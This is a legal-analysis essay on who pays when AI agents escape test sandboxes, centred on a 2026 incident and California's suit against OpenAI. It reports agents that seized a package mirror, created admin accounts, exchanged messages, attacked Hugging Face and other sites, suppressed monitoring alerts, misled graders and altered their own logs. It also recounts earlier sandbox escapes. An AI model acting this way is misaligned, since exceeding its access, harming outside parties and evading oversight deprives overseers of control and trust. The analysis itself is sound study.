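A contract can determine which company finally bears a loss, but it can't normally take away the rights of a stranger who never signed it. Under European Union law on defective products, no contractual term may limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The companies can still agree on how to divide the loss among themselves. For example, a small software firm can agree with a manufacturer that uses its component that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from the firm.

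Contracts can also reduce the damage. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, testing companies and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach their own. A laboratory could also require its testing partner to prove that a network is closed before each run.

Insurance is less settled. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior says that cyber insurance began with exclusions, or losses that a policy doesn't cover, but doesn't expect AI to follow the same path because it is a general-purpose technology. The biggest legal gap, in Lior's view, is uncertainty over whether product liability, negligence or strict liability should apply to AI agents. Lior favours strict liability but admits that it isn't popular. Operators need to read their policies closely, because cover for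 attacks on their computers may not extend to attacks launched from those computers.

### Who would pay in four cases

Suppose an agent damages a stranger's system. The table shows who would owe compensation under each view if the victim could prove what that view requires and had suffered a kind of loss the law recognises. Even a victim with a right to compensation may recover little, because the hobbyist may have no money and the developer of an open model may be hard to identify or sue.

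| View | Laboratory testing its own model | Laboratory using a partner | Company running a bought coding agent | Hobbyist running an open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careless operator pays | Laboratory | Laboratory, partner or both, depending on who was careless | Company | Hobbyist |
| The developer pays | Laboratory | Laboratory | Model's developer | Model's developer |
| Whoever built the faulty environment pays | Laboratory | Partner | Company | Hobbyist |
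| Everyone at fault pays a share | Laboratory and any careless component-maker | Laboratory, partner and any careless component-maker | Company, agent's seller and model's developer, if careless | Hobbyist, and the developer if its release was careless |
| Strict liability under current doctrine | Probably nobody, unless there is physical harm | Probably nobody, unless there is physical harm | Nobody, because such agents are in common use | Probably nobody |
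| Strict liability as Weil proposes | Laboratory | Laboratory | Model's developer, if the model is advanced enough | Model's developer, if the model is advanced enough |
| Strict liability as Porcaro suggests | Laboratory and any outside host | Whoever hosts the model and whoever uses it | Company and the model's host | Hobbyist and any outside host |
| American product liability | Nobody, because there was no sale | Nobody, because there was no sale | Agent's maker or seller, if the agent was defective | Developer, if it released a defective model for commercial reasons |
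| EU directive, from 9 December 2026 | Nobody, unless the laboratory first used the model commercially in the Union | Nobody, unless the laboratory first used the model commercially in the Union | Agent's manufacturer, for private individuals' losses only | Developer, for private individuals' losses only, if it supplied the model commercially |

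## What the operators knew, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A victim who sues an operator, partner or developer for negligence must show that the defendant should have foreseen that general kind of harm. A warning counts against an operator only if it was available before the harm happened.

### Public warnings before July 2026

When Chen and colleagues released HumanEval in 2021, they warned mainly about mistakes in generated code. The lesson was to isolate the code, which OpenAI did.

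OpenAI published a more specific warning in the 2024 system card for its o1 model. The target machine for one hacking task had failed to start because of a fault in OpenAI's test system. While looking for the target, the model found that a misconfiguration had left open the control interface for the host's containers. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag (the task's answer), then read the flag from the logs. OpenAI judged this benign, since it resembled ordinary troubleshooting, but added that it showed elements of power-seeking because the model had gained more access when its goal proved impossible.

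The July 2026 incident began much like the o1 case, with tasks that agents couldn't solve as intended and a supporting service they could misuse. An operator should have learned from the o1 case to confirm that every task works and to treat every service the agent can reach as part of the sandbox's boundary. The o1 case doesn't show that a model would attack another company, since the model stayed on OpenAI's machines. It also didn't need to find a new vulnerability.

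In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that raised unprecedented cybersecurity concerns, according to Fortune (2026). As a company's models get better at hacking, it has reason to retest the sandboxes it built for weaker ones. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a sandbox when asked to, and an agent deleted PocketOS's database without being asked. So by the end of April it was public knowledge that a leading model could escape a sandbox and that an agent might do something destructive on its own initiative. No published case involved both, but operators had little reason to assume that none would.

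Several of the incidents that now look like warnings came to light only after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's first incident, for example, happened in January, but the company didn't discover it until August.

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, other operators could no longer say that the danger was unknown. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests two days later, but AISI's agents were acting against real people between 25 and 28 July. On foreseeability alone, AISI's position would be worse than OpenAI's if OpenAI had known only what was public, but OpenAI knew more.

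### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI wrote its technical report after the attack, with the help of searches that its staff had not run at the time. Much of the report is therefore evidence of what the agents did but not of what anyone at the company knew. The table separates the two kinds of evidence.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the package mirror; left notes there; used a stranger's Hugging Face token | Unclear whether anyone noticed |
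| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the mirror; scanned the network | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | After a second alert, staff found the takeover and shut the mirror down |
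| 7 July | Began new runs | Staff resumed hacking tests with a rebuilt mirror |
| 8–13 July | Regained internet access; attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI recognised the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | After a third alert, staff connected their agents with Hugging Face |

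In May, more than six weeks before the attack, someone at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. The observation is easy to overlook because it led to no emergency, but a court would want to know which team made it and whom that team told.

The responders on 27 June understood that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network. They missed that agents had already held administrator rights over the mirror for a day. One agent had created a permanent account for itself. Over the next week, agents installed plug-ins that let them run their own commands on the mirror, and staff discovered this only after the agents' traffic had made the mirror fail.

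OpenAI then moved quickly, taking the mirror offline on 5 July, revoking the agents' credentials, and reporting the vulnerability to the mirror's maker, JFrog, the next day. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The responders had identified the message board ten days before the restart, but OpenAI maintains that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about it and didn't appreciate the significance of agents communicating with one another.

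The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the third alert. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 areas of the mirror that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Given those numbers, a thorough inspection of the mirror during the attack, if anyone had made one, would probably have revealed a serious problem.

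California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. But in its technical report, OpenAI says it made the connection itself and then informed Hugging Face. Both versions are partly true, since Hugging Face had announced its break-in four days earlier and helped confirm the match. Without the attack on its own systems, though, OpenAI might have taken much longer to suspect its agents.

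### Whether the warnings were clear at the time

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the pattern is much clearer now than it was then. It attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents reinforced one another. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so an alert about scanning was weak evidence of an emergency. The responders also saw the June alert among whatever other alerts they were handling, and a court couldn't fairly judge their decision without knowing how many others there were and how many looked just as bad.

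OpenAI also found many of the earlier signs by reviewing millions of old runs, using search methods it had improved once it knew what to look for. When it discovered a serious compromise in July, it repaired every flaw it knew about, so the agents needed new flaws to get out again.

California takes the opposite view, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Either would be enough for negligence, because an operator who ignores a warning knows about the danger, and one who misses it may still be at fault if a reasonably careful operator would have noticed.

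OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This isn't an admission of negligence, because a signal that could have led to action did not necessarily require it. The defence that the signals were clear only in hindsight is good for the first half of May, when a handful of agents left odd files on a server among an enormous number of training runs. It is weaker for 27 June, because the responders had by then correctly described the agents' behaviour. Someone who knows that a test agent is using an internal service to get into other parts of the network has a reason to stop the run, even without foreseeing what would happen with Hugging Face.

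The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. By then OpenAI knew that agents taking this test had seized administrator control of this service, and that its first alert had not led anyone to find the takeover. It also knew that the agents could find a new flaw, because they had just done so, even if it could not have known which flaw would come next. It still gave them access to a repaired copy of the same complicated product, and within hours they were sending requests to the internet through it. OpenAI could have avoided guessing whether another flaw existed by waiting for a mirror with no internet connection, or by running only tasks that needed no packages.

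Senior staff were unaware of the message board, but that does not help OpenAI much either. Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, since otherwise it could avoid fault by keeping its leaders poorly informed. The leaders' ignorance would matter more if a claimant sought punitive damages. In California, those require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct or approved it.

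### California's two claims

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident, and at the end of that month he served a subpoena on OpenAI. The state sued on 16 November 2026. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a company culture that it says put growth ahead of safety.

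California is suing under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which, as the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) explains, prohibits illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state did not claim negligence, though it could have tried, as Florida did in June in an unrelated suit over ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida also pleaded strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

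California's choice makes sense because it mainly wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. A negligence claim compensates someone for an injury, and most of the known losses belong to Hugging Face and other organisations that aren't parties to the suit. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the remedies sought as an injunction, an order to stop the harm, disgorgement (giving up profits made through the unlawful conduct) and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

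The size of those penalties depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

which a company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice. If it found that OpenAI's assurances had misled a million Californian users and counted each of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The injunction may matter more than either figure, because it could bind OpenAI's future tests.

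### What a nuisance claim must prove

A public nuisance is a condition, such as polluted air, that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. California would have to show that OpenAI created or helped create such a condition, and that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. To decide whether it is unreasonable, a court weighs the seriousness of the harm against the social usefulness of the defendant's conduct.

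This looks a little like Learned Hand's negligence test, but a nuisance claim concerns the condition that the defendant's conduct creates. A company can therefore create a nuisance even if it is careful at each step, while carelessness that affects only one neighbour does not create one.

California's difficulty is therefore showing harm to the public, since the attack on Hugging Face harmed a company and some of its users. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anything that depends on a computer or an internet connection, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against them. The suit also accuses OpenAI of endangering the state's own computer systems, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). A judge may ask whether a risk this diffuse already interferes with anyone's life or property.

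OpenAI can also argue that capability tests are valuable. Their value is a strong reason to run them somewhere, but a weaker reason to run them with a connected mirror. OpenAI could add that it has already ended the nuisance by removing the mirror and moving its research workloads into microVMs. The state has some evidence that the problem continues. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that the state relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

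The consumer-protection claim may be easier to prove, because the state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff were seeing. California alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while breaking its internal policies. An attorney general suing under this law generally has to show that the statements were likely to deceive people, but not that any particular customer relied on them or lost money. OpenAI's best defence would be that it described its safeguards accurately and never promised they were perfect. The wording and date of each promise would matter, since a statement about monitoring that was fair in April might have been misleading after 27 June.

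### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta rounds this to "80 known incidents".

A loss of control could be anything from an unauthorised edit on a website to the takeover of a production server, so the number doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents have broken into 80 companies. California says OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about the full set of incidents, and has answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organisations.

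The incidents the complaint does identify vary a good deal. Stanciuc lists earlier cases involving the code package repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

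For negligence in July, the total matters less than how many of these incidents OpenAI knew about before 7 July. An incident from June that the company discovered in September is evidence of how its agents behaved, and perhaps of how poor its monitoring was, but it can't show that anyone disregarded the incident in July. For nuisance, all 80 are relevant, including those after the attack, because the state is trying to prove that a dangerous condition exists and will continue.

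### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. The company also intends to keep working with the attorney general. The suit is weeks old, and no judge has yet tested the allegations or the defence.

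Anthropic, Meta and AISI have also had incidents, so OpenAI's reply has some merit as a complaint about fairness. It is a much weaker defence to negligence, because a court may find that a whole industry has been careless. The comparison also omits an unusual fact about OpenAI's case. Unlike Anthropic, where nobody had noticed an open connection, OpenAI had staff who noticed one, found that the service involved had been taken over, and then restarted the tests.

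OpenAI's claim to openness is also only partly supported. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unusually detailed technical report, which contains most of the evidence against the company. But the report covers one attack and contains little about the other incidents, which the state says it cannot get OpenAI to explain.

### Other states, and what the law requires companies to report

Fifteen states have joined in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI and asserting that its conduct may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The error matters legally because American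 product liability generally doesn't cover an unreleased model.

Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, in the same week as several private plaintiffs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that many of the states' claims echo those Meta had recently settled over social media's effects on children. The states' suits are unlikely to establish who was at fault for a test harness. A claim by Hugging Face would address that question more directly, but the limits on recovering purely financial losses might discourage the company from suing.

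California also has a frontier AI law, SB 53. As enacted in 2025, it requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A days-long break-in at another company can therefore fall outside both categories.

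Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's agents tried to mislead automated graders, and sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs. But deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company could argue in good faith that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify, which is a weakness in a law meant to warn the state about dangerous models.

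In February a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, including by requiring better cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

A wider reporting duty would help outsiders most if it covered near misses. A confidential report of the takeover on 5 July would have let regulators ask about the restart before Hugging Face was harmed, but only if the deadline had been much shorter than 15 days. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to go further by giving federal investigators direct access to companies' records after an incident and having them publish their findings so that other laboratories can learn from them.

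### The facts that would decide a negligence case

If Hugging Face, or someone else with a recoverable loss, sued OpenAI for negligence, the argument would be about a few decisions, because OpenAI's own report already contains much of the basic chronology.

The court would first need to know why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue. If OpenAI had a rule requiring staff to stop any agent that moved into other parts of the network, and they broke it, that would be good evidence of carelessness. It wouldn't automatically prove negligence, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. If there was no such rule, the court would have to ask whether a careful laboratory would have had one.

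It would then examine the two days between the discovery of the takeover and the restart. Who approved the restart, and had they read the responders' findings from June? Did anyone attack the rebuilt mirror to look for other ways out? Hand's formula shows why the answers matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that keeping the hacking tests off for another two weeks would have cost OpenAI $2 million, and that a break-in at an outside company would cause a loss of $20 million. Waiting would have been the reasonable choice if the probability of a break-in exceeded

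$2 million / $20 million = 10%

In April, OpenAI might honestly have put the probability far below that. By 7 July it would have needed a good reason for an estimate that low, such as having seriously tried and failed to break the new mirror. Evidence of such an attempt would be the most useful thing OpenAI could produce. The company paused some of its most important training for two weeks after the attack, so it could hardly argue that a delay that long was impossible.

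Causation is much easier to show for the July decision than for June, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached it through the service that OpenAI had just put back. Those agents came from runs that began on 7 July, so stopping one run in June wouldn't by itself have prevented the attack. A claimant would have to show that stopping it would have led staff to find the takeover earlier and replace the mirror instead of patching it. There may also be a connection through training. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. If staff had closed both in May, the resulting model might have been less inclined to look for them. Training records could show whether that is likely.

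Some of this evidence may come out in California's case even though the state hasn't pleaded negligence. To show that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive, the state will want the June alert, the messages about it and the reasons for the restart. If a finding about what OpenAI knew is necessary to the court's judgment, California law may let a later claimant use that finding against the company without proving it again. If the case settles, later claimants probably won't have such a finding to use.
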